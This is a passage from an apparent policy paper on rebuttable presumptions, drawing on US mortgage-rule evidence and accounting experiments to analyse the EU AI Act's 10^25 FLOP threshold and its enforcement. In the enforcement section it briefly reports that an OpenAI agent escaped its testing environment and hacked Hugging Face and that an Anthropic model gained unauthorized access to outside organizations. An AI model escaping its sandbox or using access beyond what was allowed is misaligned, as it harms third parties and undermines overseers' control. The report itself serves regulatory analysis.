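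The evidence on prices is weaker than the evidence on refusals. None of the nine lenders charged extra for loans above the line, and only 28% of the 81 lenders that answered a survey question about it did so. Researchers at the Federal Reserve found a price difference of about 0.25 points, but it grew gradually from 2015 and did not appear as soon as the rule took effect.

The nine lenders' approval rates above the 43% line fell for borrowers at every level of income and credit score, and the loans they still made there were no less likely to fall into early delinquency than before. This suggests that lenders weren't using the line to pick out bad risks, and the CFPB concluded that they were probably avoiding lawsuits and related risks. DeFusco and colleagues found that among jumbo loans from 2005 to 2008, those just above 43% defaulted about as often as those just below. Across the whole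 market, higher debt went with more defaults, but they estimated that applying the limit to every loan made in 2007 would have lowered the share that defaulted within five years by only about 0.2 percentage points, when that share was as high as 24%.

Lenders had feared lawsuits, but according to DeFusco and colleagues, nobody had sued under the rule by January 2019, five years after it took effect. Lenders may have prevented some suits by refusing doubtful loans, and few borrowers were in default, so few had a reason to sue. The CFPB had predicted that the legal risk would keep only a relatively small number of people from getting a loan. It estimated the expected cost of litigation reasonably well but underestimated how many lenders would leave the business rather than bear that cost.

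### Was a rebuttable presumption worse than a safe harbor?

Researchers can, at least in principle, answer this question by looking at the price line, which separates the conclusive presumption from the rebuttable one. They can't use the debt line, because it separates a safe harbor from no presumption at all. If lenders thought the difference between the two presumptions important, some would have cut a rate from 1.55 points above the average to 1.45.

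The CFPB looked for such cuts in about 60,000 loans from seven of its lender examinations and found no new cluster of loans below the price line in 2014. Lenders also kept making expensive loans. The share of loans above the line rose slightly after 2014 for ordinary houses, though it stayed below 4%. It changed little for factory-built homes, where more than three-quarters of loans are above the line.

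The price line was older than the rule, so these findings do not show that lenders considered a rebuttable presumption as good as a safe harbor. In 2008 the Federal Reserve had already required lenders to consider a borrower's ability to repay an expensive loan, using the same 1.5-point cut-off, and had given them a rebuttable presumption if they followed certain procedures. Lenders had no such duty for cheaper loans until 2014, when they also gained a safe harbor for cheaper loans that were qualified mortgages. A lender that crossed the price line therefore took on additional legal risk both before and after the change. If that risk had always put lenders off, a comparison of 2013 with 2014 would not reveal it. The CFPB thinks the 2008 rule probably explains why it found so little.

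The studies also had few loans near the cut-off to examine. More than 90% of the loans in the CFPB's sample were priced less than one percentage point above the average, and fewer than 2% were above the cut-off. DeFusco and colleagues' sample of more than 140,000 jumbo loans included only 120 expensive ones.

Among mortgages that lenders had packaged and sold to private investors, the CFPB found 165 with a rebuttable presumption. Their rates were about one percentage point higher than those on similar loans with a safe harbor, almost as large a gap as the 1.19 points for loans that weren't qualified mortgages. Part of the one-point gap reflects how the loans are classified rather than a penalty for lacking a safe harbor, because a loan has only a rebuttable presumption if its rate is high.

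The number of successful rebuttals doesn't help either, because there were no lawsuits. When the CFPB wrote the rule, it expected the risk of litigation over these loans to be "quite modest", and the first five years are consistent with that. But those years don't show what would happen in a recession, when many borrowers facing foreclosure would have a reason to challenge the presumption and a lawyer looking for a defense.

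### An exemption larger than the rule

The CFPB had expected the temporary exemption to shrink as the housing market recovered. It thought Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would buy fewer loans and private lenders would develop a healthy business in loans above the 43% debt limit without any presumption. Instead, the two companies' share of conventional home-purchase loans up to $417,000, the usual limit on what they could buy, rose from 69% in 2013 to 71% in 2017. Jumbo loans, to which the debt limit mainly applied, made up only about 5% of the market in 2014.

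Lenders had reasons to prefer the exemption. Many found the CFPB's 11 pages of instructions for calculating income and debt ambiguous, and the agency had not revised them since 2013. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's guides each had over 100 pages on the subject, and the companies updated them often. A lender that followed the guides could also sell its loans easily. Private investors were a poor substitute for the two companies as buyers. They bought less than $20 billion of newly made mortgages packaged as securities in 2017, down from over $1 trillion in 2005.

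The exemption also grew without any decision by the CFPB. In July 2017 Fannie Mae dropped some extra conditions for borrowers with debt ratios above 45%. Loans to these borrowers rose from 6% of its purchases in June to 19% in December, and Fannie Mae tightened its criteria again in March 2018. By early 2018, 29% of Fannie Mae's loans and 21% of Freddie Mac's had debt ratios above 43%, up from 13% and 14% in 2013. The CFPB's limit was still 43%, but a company that wanted to buy mortgages was deciding how many loans could exceed it.

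So the exemption did override the debt limit for most of the market. It covered most conventional loans from the first day, rather than expanding through a series of similar cases as in Volokh's slippery slopes. Exempt loans still had to meet the definition's limits on fees and its ban on interest-only payments, and the two companies kept debt limits of their own. At the time of the CFPB's assessment, only 5% to 8% of conventional home-purchase loans had debt ratios above 45%, down from about a quarter in 2005 to 2007.

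The exemption was hard to end even though it had an expiry date. The CFPB estimated that letting it expire would affect 957,000 loans a year, or 16% of all first mortgages made in 2018. In October 2020, less than three months before the deadline, the agency extended the exemption until a new definition of a qualified mortgage became mandatory.

### From debt to price

The new definition, issued in December 2020, dropped the 43% limit. A typical first mortgage would now qualify if its rate was less than 2.25 percentage points above the average, with higher limits for small loans. The line between the conclusive and the rebuttable presumption stayed at 1.5 points. The law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *CFPB Finalizes Qualified Mortgage Changes* (2020), quotes the agency's view that price is "a more holistic and flexible measure" of ability to repay than the debt ratio alone.

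The table shows how the change affects large first mortgages that meet all the other conditions.

| Debt ratio | Rate above the average | Protection under the 2014 rule | Protection under the 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 point | Safe harbor | Safe harbor |
| 40% | 2 points | Rebuttable presumption | Rebuttable presumption |
| 40% | 3 points | Rebuttable presumption | None |
| 48%, exempt | 1 point | Safe harbor | Safe harbor |
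| 48%, not exempt | 1 point | None | Safe harbor |

The new test allows more debt but sets a stricter limit on price. The CFPB could defend the change as correcting a poor proxy, because the debt limit only weakly predicted defaults among jumbo loans. The change also fits Gillette's argument that exemptions are hard to take back, since the CFPB ended this one by rewriting the rule so that most loans that had relied on the exemption could qualify without it.

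Lenders must still "consider" a borrower's debt ratio or the income left after debts, so a standard has replaced the bright line. One industry commenter remarked that a borrower whose debts took up 100% of income could pass such a test, and consumer groups asked the CFPB to rule out extreme cases explicitly. The final rule requires lenders to keep written policies on how they take debt and income into account. It also gives them a small safe harbor for checking a borrower's finances if they follow the handbooks of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or certain government agencies. The safe harbor covers only particular versions of the handbooks, so Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can't widen it by editing theirs.

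A price test has an advantage over a debt test because a lender that cuts its rate to qualify gives the borrower a cheaper loan. The test also adjusts automatically as interest rates change. But it compares each loan with the rest of the market, so if lenders in general underestimate a risk, they will charge too little for it and receive a safe harbor for the loans that most need scrutiny. The AI Act has a similar weakness because it compares each model with the most advanced ones.

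A second rule from December 2020 lets some loans gain more protection by "seasoning" into the safe harbor, according to another law firm's summary, Hunton's *CFPB Issues Final Rules Relating to General QMs and Seasoned QMs*. In the version the CFPB had proposed that August, a fixed-rate loan would qualify after 36 months if it had performed well and the lender had kept it on its own books. Protection would then depend on how the loan had performed rather than on a forecast made before the first payment. Because the lender would bear any losses in the meantime, it would also have a reason to lend carefully.

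### Many small loans and a few large models

A lender loses little by refusing one mortgage. The nine lenders in the CFPB's assessment together gave up an estimated $20 million to $26 million a year in profits by not making certain loans outside the definition. A developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP may give up its main product. It also has far more reason to pay for a legal argument, since it can spread the cost over all the revenue from a model, whereas a lender would have to defend each loan separately. The lenders' caution is therefore weak evidence that AI developers will stay below a threshold when they have a chance of rebutting the presumption it creates.

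The presumptions also favor opposite sides. A mortgage lender keeps its protection if no borrower sues, whereas an AI provider that does nothing keeps all its duties.

Bunching would also be hard to detect among AI models. DeFusco and colleagues had more than a million loans, an exempt market for comparison and 13 earlier years of data to test their method on. If three of a few dozen models used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, that could easily be chance, and the 30% margin of error that the European Commission allows in compute estimates would make any pattern even harder to see.

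The retreat by lenders that relied on brokers may carry over better, because it depended less on loan size than on who held the evidence. A company that substantially modifies another developer's model may have to argue about risks that depend on training data and tests it has never seen. Like a lender relying on a broker's file, it might stay within the limit even when it had a good case for exceeding it.

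## Experiments and surveys on how people apply lines with exceptions

Experimenters can isolate the effect of a rule's wording by giving similar people the same case under differently worded rules. Few experiments have tested a rebuttable presumption directly. Most experiments instead compare a precise rule with a vague standard, many of them in accounting, where managers often want flattering figures and auditors can refuse to approve them.

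### How clients get past their auditors

Auditors see companies get around a line in two ways. American rules once required a company to record a machine lease as an asset and a debt if the lease covered at least 75% of the machine's useful life. A company that leased a machine expected to last ten years for eight of them could argue that the machine would last eleven, or it could shorten the lease to seven.

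For *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at one large firm to describe clients they believed were trying to manage earnings, that is, to steer reported profits toward a figure that suited management. The auditors recalled 515 attempts. The table uses the counts from *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson 2002), a review of this research. A standard counts as precise if it has a numerical threshold or specifically allows or forbids the accounting treatment.

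| Accounting standard | What the client did | Attempts | Auditor required a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Relied on a judgment or estimate | 156 | 97 (62%) |
| Precise | Restructured the deal | 46 | 7 (15%) |
| Imprecise | Relied on a judgment or estimate | 292 | 115 (39%) |
| Imprecise | Restructured the deal | 21 | 7 (33%) |

Precise standards helped auditors win arguments but gave them almost no way to stop a client who restructured a deal. Clients seem to have known this, since restructuring made up 23% of attempts under precise standards and 7% under imprecise ones. Among the attempts that auditors let through, the shares were 40% and 7%, respectively.

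Precision seems to shift gaming from argument to restructuring. Auditors corrected 51% of attempts under precise standards and 39% under imprecise ones, so precision didn't let more gaming through overall. But auditors could report only the attempts they had noticed, and a well-restructured deal may not look like an attempt. Precise standards also tend to govern different kinds of transactions, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

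Some of the precise standards included an exception that favored the auditor. They warned that the criteria did not apply in all circumstances, which let an auditor look past a deal's form to its substance. Auditors were usually reluctant to do so when the client clearly met the criteria. The European Commission's power to designate AI models below 10^25 FLOP is a similar exception. It may go unused for the same reason, since an official who invokes it has to overrule a company that stayed below the published threshold.

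### One lease, two wordings

In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) ran two experiments in which chief financial officers decided how to report a lease. Officers applying a less precise standard agreed with each other more than those applying a more precise one, and were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment, which keeps the lease off the balance sheet. A strong audit committee (the board members who oversee a company's accounts) made officers less likely to choose that treatment only under the more precise standard.

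One possible explanation for why vagueness made people more careful is that an officer who meets a numerical test has a ready defense, while one who relies on a vague phrase has to worry that a regulator will disagree. Morse predicts the same caution near a sure shipwreck, where a vague standard governs people who haven't crossed the line.

The officers could not change the lease, so the experiments tested only how they classified it. The experiments are therefore a weaker test of the shift toward restructuring than the auditors' survey, but they suggest that a vague standard can stop some aggressive reporting before an auditor sees it.

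The result has proved fragile. Hunter, Rose and colleagues, in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, partly repeated the experiment with 135 senior finance staff from the United States and Bangladesh. Each played the controller of a company just short of its profit forecast. The American wording set the line at 75% of the asset's life, and the international wording set it at "the major part" of that life. The experiment also varied whether managers could immediately sell the shares they received as pay or had to wait at least five years. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the flattering treatment) to 10 (definitely the unflattering one).

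| Managers' shares | Vague wording | Precise wording |
|---|---|---|
| Can be sold at any time | 6.93 | 5.60 |
| Locked for five years or more | 5.09 | 6.39 |
| All participants | 6.05 | 5.99 |

Overall, the wording made no difference. When managers could sell the shares at once, reporting was more cautious under the vague wording, as in the earlier study, but the pattern reversed when the shares were locked. The reversal is statistically significant (p = 0.026), but neither gap is significant by itself. A standard test on the published averages and spreads gives p-values of about 0.09 and 0.15.

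The proposed explanation had less support. *Discussion of Standard precision and aggressive financial reporting* (Hopkins 2019) reports that officers in the 2011 study rated their concern about second-guessing at 6.64 on average under the vague standard and 2.14 under the precise one. In the comparable half of the newer study, the ratings were 5.43 and 5.69.

Hopkins also questions whether a manager would look for leeway in the wording of the standard. The lease in the experiment ran for seven years, with an option to renew for an eighth, and the equipment had a ten-year life. The lease therefore covered either 70% or 80% of that life, depending on whether the renewal terms were so favorable that the company was sure to accept them. Applying the "precise" rule still required a judgment about the facts. A compute threshold has the same weakness when a provider can argue about which operations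 count.

Seven of the nine published experiments of this type that Hopkins lists from the preceding decade were about leases. Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Do principles- vs. rules-based standards have a differential impact* (2009), 114 experienced auditors were more willing to tolerate earnings management under rules-based standards. Braun, Haynes and colleagues (2015), in *Principles-based vs. rules-based accounting standards*, found the opposite when they asked auditors about interest costs instead of leases. Incentives probably matter at least as much as the wording of standards.

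### Stricter tests and looser readings

An experiment on American tax advisers suggests that a legislature worried about erosion could achieve less than it expects by raising the rebuttal standard. Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995, reviewed by Nelson) gave professional tax preparers either a lenient or a stringent standard for taking a client's side. Those given the stringent standard read the evidence more generously, and their decisions were as aggressive as those of the other group.

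The tax preparers were working for a client, but the official who decides a rebuttal is supposed to be neutral. The finding therefore applies best where a company assesses itself, as under the AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems. It applies less to Article 52, although an official who wants to exempt a model could do the same.

Earlier decisions can also leave people room to favor a client. Salterio and Koonce (1997) asked audit managers and partners to rule on a client's accounting after seeing how others had handled similar cases. The auditors tended to insist on a treatment when all the precedents favored it, but to accept the client's preferred treatment when the precedents were mixed. Marchant and colleagues (1993) found that experienced tax preparers were more likely than students to pick a poorly matching precedent if it helped the client.

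This is laboratory evidence for part of Volokh's slippery slope argument. Once a regulator grants a first release, its record is no longer uniform, and experienced advocates are good at exaggerating how closely a new case resembles the earlier one. The EU's General Court has held that the Commission need not follow its earlier decisions about other companies, which weakens the legal argument from precedent. Officials may still find a release easier to justify to themselves once a colleague has granted one.

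Drafters could try to keep a rebuttal standard stable by replacing words with numbers, as American accounting rules do when they define "more likely than not" as a probability above 50%. Audit managers disagree about how likely "probable" is, and their reading changes with the context. But studies conflict on whether numbers produce more agreement. One found that auditors agreed more when they judged risk in numbers, and two found that they agreed more when they used phrases. Nelson concludes that numerical probabilities don't materially improve communication. Replacing "manifestly" with a percentage might therefore do little to make the Commission's decisions more consistent.

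A structured way of deciding may help more. Backof, Bamber and Carpenter (2016), in *Do auditor judgment frameworks help in constraining aggressive reporting?*, tested methods of reasoning on managers and partners at the four largest audit firms. Weighing the pros and cons of alternative accounting treatments helped these auditors resist aggressive reporting under less precise standards. A regulator could likewise require officials to write out the case against a release before granting it.

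### A presumption that auditors rebut themselves

In auditing, International Standard on Auditing 240 (ISA 240) sets a rebuttable presumption that a company's revenue figures carry a risk of fraud, because many past frauds involved recording sales too early or inventing them. An auditor may rebut the presumption for simple revenue streams, such as the rent from a single property. The American version is much the same, and the Journal of Accountancy's *Evaluating fraud risks related to revenue recognition* stresses that auditors who rebut the presumption should record their reasons.

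Nobody appears to have published a count of how often auditors do this. The available evidence is anecdotal and suggests that some auditors rely too heavily on the presumption. *Question corner*, a column from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes auditors who had rated the risk in revenue as very high and then complained that they had to test too many sales records. When the columnist asked what the actual risks were, many could cite only the presumption.

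These auditors came forward because they had a problem, so they may not be typical. But their behavior resembles that of the American judges and pretrial officers who seem to give the detention presumption more weight than the law does. An auditor who rebuts the presumption has to defend that decision if fraud later comes to light, while one who leaves it in place only has to do more testing. Leaving it in place also means the auditor never has to work out what could go wrong at that company, which is the purpose of assessing the risk.

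The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board approved a revised version of the standard, *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), in March 2025, and it applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. Ciferi, a supplier of audit templates, reports in its guide *ISA 240 Revised 2024 everything that changed* that the revision removes the principle that auditors may accept records as genuine. That principle was also a presumption, and it favored the company.

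### The text of a rule and its purpose

Philosophers of law have long argued about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. H. L. A. Hart held that the words settle at least the clear cases. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working military truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but Fuller thought nobody could decide whether it broke the rule without asking what the rule was for.

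In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020), Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida tested how a rule's text and purpose affect ordinary people's judgments of whether someone has broken it. They compared cases in which someone violated the text but not the purpose with cases in which someone defeated the purpose but complied with the text. Both text and purpose affected participants' judgments, but text had the stronger effect. Participants gave more weight to purpose under conditions that favored spontaneous judgment and more weight to text under conditions that favored analysis.

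Hannikainen and colleagues then ran a larger set of studies with 5,794 participants, reported in *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (2022). People in 15 countries generally put the letter of a rule ahead of its spirit, though to very different degrees, and legal experts did so more than laypeople. In one study, giving pairs of participants an incentive to match answers without communicating pushed them closer to the literal meaning. Schelling's account of conspicuous limits predicts this result, because the text is the one thing each participant can expect the other to see.

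These findings give some reason to expect that trained officials with time to think won't invent exceptions freely. They also show why a formal exception could matter. Under a provision such as Article 52, the decision-maker must consider more than the number, and so has less reason to follow the text literally. The participants had no such instruction. They decided whether someone had broken a rule, and could not excuse a violation or demand more evidence.

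### Pressures that experiments leave out

In *Does the Change to Principles-Based Accounting Increase Juror Assessments of Auditor Liability?*, the jury study closest to the accounting debate, 124 jurors at a county court each judged an auditor in one of four versions of a case. The versions differed in whether the accounting standard was principles-based or rules-based, and in how severe the client's losses were. The study did not vary presumptions. A more direct test of them would give every juror the same evenly balanced evidence, and tell half of them that the defendant had to produce some evidence and the other half that the defendant had to persuade them. Under Thayer's and Morgan's theories, the two groups should reach opposite verdicts.

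Even that experiment would capture only a single decision by someone who will never meet the parties again, whereas regulators and large companies deal with each other for years. Some experiments with auditors hint at how a continuing relationship affects judgment. Beeler and Hunton (2002), also in Nelson's review, found that audit partners judged a client more likely to survive when they needed to keep the client after charging a low first fee, or hoped to sell it other services. A regulator has no fees to protect, but it may depend on a developer's cooperation for information about the next model.

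The line is also fixed in experiments. A finance officer in a study can't lobby for a different threshold or ask a minister to call the regulator. In practice, accounting boards change their lines, and in 2016 they replaced both of the lease standards Hunter and colleagues used.

The survey of auditors comes closer to these pressures because it drew on real clients, with real money at stake. Nelson and colleagues found that auditors were more likely to demand a correction when the client was small. Small companies may have worse accounting, since auditors often explained their corrections by saying the client seemed unaware of the rules. Or large clients may have more bargaining power, and the companies that can afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP are rarely small.

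## The 10^25 line in operation

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The 10^25 threshold has therefore had little time to weaken. No exception to it has become public, and the number hasn't changed. But developers now get far more capability from each operation than they did when legislators chose the number, and companies, experts and EU governments have asked for it to be updated.

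### No exceptions on the public record

The European Commission's text of Article 52 requires lists of systemic-risk models but sets no date for the first one. As of December 5, 2026, no list or decision on a rebuttal appeared to be public.

Providers may have filed no rebuttals, they may have filed some and then withdrawn them, or the Commission may have accepted a few without announcing it. Outsiders can't tell which happened, although unannounced exemptions would matter far more than no filings at all.

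It is quite plausible that few providers have tried to rebut the presumption. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice, so they have already accepted much of what a successful rebuttal would let them avoid. A leading developer would also have to argue in writing that its new model trails its rivals' models, which would contradict what it tells customers. Companies that have a model slightly over the threshold and don't claim to be at the frontier are more likely to apply.

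The Commission seems to have a working idea of which providers have systemic-risk models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, put additional questions to these providers in August 2026. Publishing the names would let researchers compare them with independent estimates of training compute and ask why a particular model was missing.

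### Private dialogue and formal questions

For the first year, the AI Office relied on what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses with providers how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and said it would, if anything, intensify them once it could impose penalties. It keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Those powers include demanding information or access to a model, requiring safety measures, fining the provider and ordering a model off the market.

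On August 24, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent providers its first requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, calls the supervision before then "very cooperative" and says the AI Office wrote the requests on the assumption that companies had used that time to check whether they met the criteria for systemic risk. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that more than 30 providers received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission didn't publish the full list.

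Some of the questions concerned two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent its requests after finding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

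From what is known, the AI Office's talks with providers look mostly like supervision, in which a company changes its practices to satisfy a duty. They would be bargaining if the office changed the duty, or who owes it, to satisfy the company. The office questioned many providers at once and moved to formal requests when voluntary answers fell short. Nothing public suggests that any provider used the talks to get a model out of the regulated class.

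But the talks are also where an unrecorded exception would naturally arise. An official might tell a provider that its arguments would fail, and the provider might not file them. Or an official might agree that a model isn't really general-purpose, so the provider never has to notify. Neither conversation would produce a reasoned decision that a competitor could challenge. Under the Digital Markets Act, outsiders can at least count 15 rebuttals and see their results.

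Dialogue could also soften the duties. The Act's requirement that providers assess and mitigate systemic risks is a standard, and much of its content will come from what the AI Office accepts in these meetings. A developer that can negotiate how much testing is enough has less reason to contest whether it must test at all. The threshold could then look firm, with no successful rebuttals, even as the duties it triggers weaken. The AI Office could make this easier to detect by publishing annual totals of notifications, rebuttals filed, rebuttals withdrawn and models released, without naming anyone.

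### More capability below the line

Three techniques let a developer build a more capable model without crossing the threshold, and developers use all three for reasons unrelated to European law.

The first is distillation. A model that imitates a larger "parent" learns faster than it would from ordinary text, because the parent has already done much of the work of finding patterns. Suppose a parent has 400 billion parameters and trained on 21 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer uses it to write 5 trillion tokens of training text for a model with 40 billion parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training takes six:

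generating the text: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24

training the small model: 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24

The total is 5.2 × 10^24, about half the threshold, even counting the text the developer generated. The small model may also spread more widely than its parent because it is cheaper to run.

A second technique uses the compute after training. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and pick the best, so the same model can be much more capable for a customer who pays for longer reasoning. If a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 2 × 10^15 operations. The provider would have to serve five billion such answers to use 10^25 operations, and none of that compute would count toward the threshold unless the provider used the answers in training.

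The third is algorithmic progress, meaning better model designs, data and training methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or a third of the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. Nobody needs to suppose that DeepSeek was evading the AI Act. It had a limited supply of chips and a strong reason to economize.

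In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and its developer rewards good results. The compute this uses counts toward the threshold, but it can add a lot of capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of overall capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's own capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as before. Developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning at roughly the same time. The timing doesn't prove that this caused the faster growth, but 10^25 operations clearly produce a more capable model than they did in 2023.

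Deliberate avoidance would be hard to distinguish from any of this. Providers calculate their own compute, and the AI Office mostly has to rely on their figures. In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results, Uuk reports. Without that capacity, a provider at 1.2 × 10^25 could describe some of its training as discarded experiments without anyone outside the company knowing.

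#### Models that stay in the laboratory

A developer might also avoid the Act by not releasing a model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu sees this exclusion as a structural gap, because the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still in internal testing. The exclusion applies regardless of training compute, so even a model trained with 10^27 operations would be outside the Act if nobody had placed it on the market.

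Developers can't rely on that, however. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that a model kept in-house may still fall under the Act. Recital 97, in the preamble, would exempt a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its public products would struggle to qualify, because the model may be essential to those products and may pose systemic risk. Still, recitals can't override articles, and legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents.

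The presumption in Article 51 applies only to models that already meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. Neither the provider's burden of proof nor a lower threshold would extend it to a model outside that definition. This gap may come to matter more than the threshold, since leading developers have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell.

#### ESM3 and designation from below

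The Commission can counter avoidance by designating a model below the threshold. The best-argued candidate so far is ESM3, the biology model trained with about 10^24 FLOP. EvolutionaryScale trained it on billions of protein sequences, structures and descriptions of protein function. For a task such as designing a new protein, it may be more useful than a general language model trained with a hundred times the compute.

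Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP to catch ESM3 would be a poor solution. The presumption would then also cover a great many ordinary language models, almost all of them far from the frontier, and their providers would have to file dozens of rebuttals. Designation applies only to the model selected, but the Commission has to build the case for it. No designation of ESM3 or any other model appeared to be public by early December 2026.

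The Commission seems to be in no hurry to use this power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note, seen by MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. It was unclear whether the Commission would still do any work on the criteria in 2026. If it reviews the threshold first and the criteria later, it will decide how many models to release from the presumption before it has improved its means of identifying models below the threshold that pose systemic risk.

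### Pressure to move the number

In late 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and said that only "a handful of companies" made models with systemic risk. By June 2025, however, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had identified more than 30 models from 12 developers that it believed were over the threshold. Its figures are partly estimates, because many developers don't disclose their compute. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

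*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry response to the Commission's 2025 consultation filed in the German parliament's lobby register, urged the Commission to raise the line to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties began on August 2, 2025. It argued that 10^25 had become too blunt and covered less capable models than legislators had intended. The criticism is fair, since the number is fixed while training runs keep growing. Erben and colleagues, the Commission's outside advisers, also recommended 10^26.

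The same response asked for several less conspicuous changes. One would have let providers exclude the compute they use to generate synthetic training data, arguing that much of this data never reaches the final training run. The Commission kept that compute in the count. Another concerned a draft of the code of practice, which would have spared a modified version of a model with systemic risk some safety work if it scored no higher than the original on any leading test of general capability. The response proposed applying this condition to only a majority of relevant test categories, and suggested six, including software engineering and "autonomy, planning and tool use". A modified model could then beat the original in those two, which are among the more worrying categories, and still count as no more capable.

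Requests like these show that a threshold's effect depends on what counts toward it as well as on the number. A company that can't get 10^25 raised may gain almost as much from a narrower definition of what counts, and far fewer people will notice the change.

Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to change the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so when Bertuzzi wrote. Between September 2024 and June 2025, its Joint Research Centre assembled a pool of outside experts, and JRC (2025) lists six resulting reports, including one on compute thresholds. The 2026 priority list included a review, but the Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026, still has the original 10^25 threshold, and no amendment seems to have followed by early December.

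That text includes the Digital Omnibus on AI, the package of changes the EU adopted that month. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Although the Act was under general pressure, legislators left the rebuttable threshold in Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. The high-risk rules affect far more companies, and the technical standards for them were late, which is probably enough to explain the difference. The option to rebut may also have helped protect the threshold, since anyone who complained that 10^25 was too low could be told to file a rebuttal.

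The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments vote, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. This is much easier than amending a statute, and one well-timed decision by the Commission could release dozens of models from the presumption.

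### What a line at 10^26 would have missed

The case for 10^26 became much weaker in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the line "In many cases they used considerably less", and the poster adds that the figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the main run.

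The table applies the two thresholds to four models. Aldermoor's is the invented language model from earlier, and the others are also invented.

| Model | Training compute | Line at 10^25 | Line at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized biology model | 10^24 | Free unless the Commission acts | Free unless the Commission acts |
| Aldermoor's model, well behind the frontier | 2.3 × 10^25 | Covered unless Aldermoor rebuts | Free unless the Commission acts |
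| Efficient model at the frontier | 8 × 10^25 | Covered, and a rebuttal should fail | Free unless the Commission acts |
| Very large model at the frontier | 3 × 10^26 | Covered, and a rebuttal should fail | Covered, and a rebuttal should fail |

Raising the line would free Aldermoor from the presumption, as supporters of the change intend. It would also free the efficient frontier model, which is the kind of model the Act is meant to cover. Its provider would have no compute-based duty to notify, so in practice the Commission would have to find the model and make the case for designating it.

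Raising the line from 10^25 to 10^26 would therefore shift the burden of proof for every model between the two. Suppose there are 40 such models, eight of them at the frontier, and the AI Office has the staff to decide five cases a year. With the line at 10^25, it could release five of the 32 harmless models in the first year, and the duties would still apply needlessly to the other 27. With the line at 10^26, it could designate five of the eight frontier models, and the other three would have no duties attached. In this example, the higher line is better only if missing a frontier model does less than nine times as much harm as needlessly classifying a harmless one.

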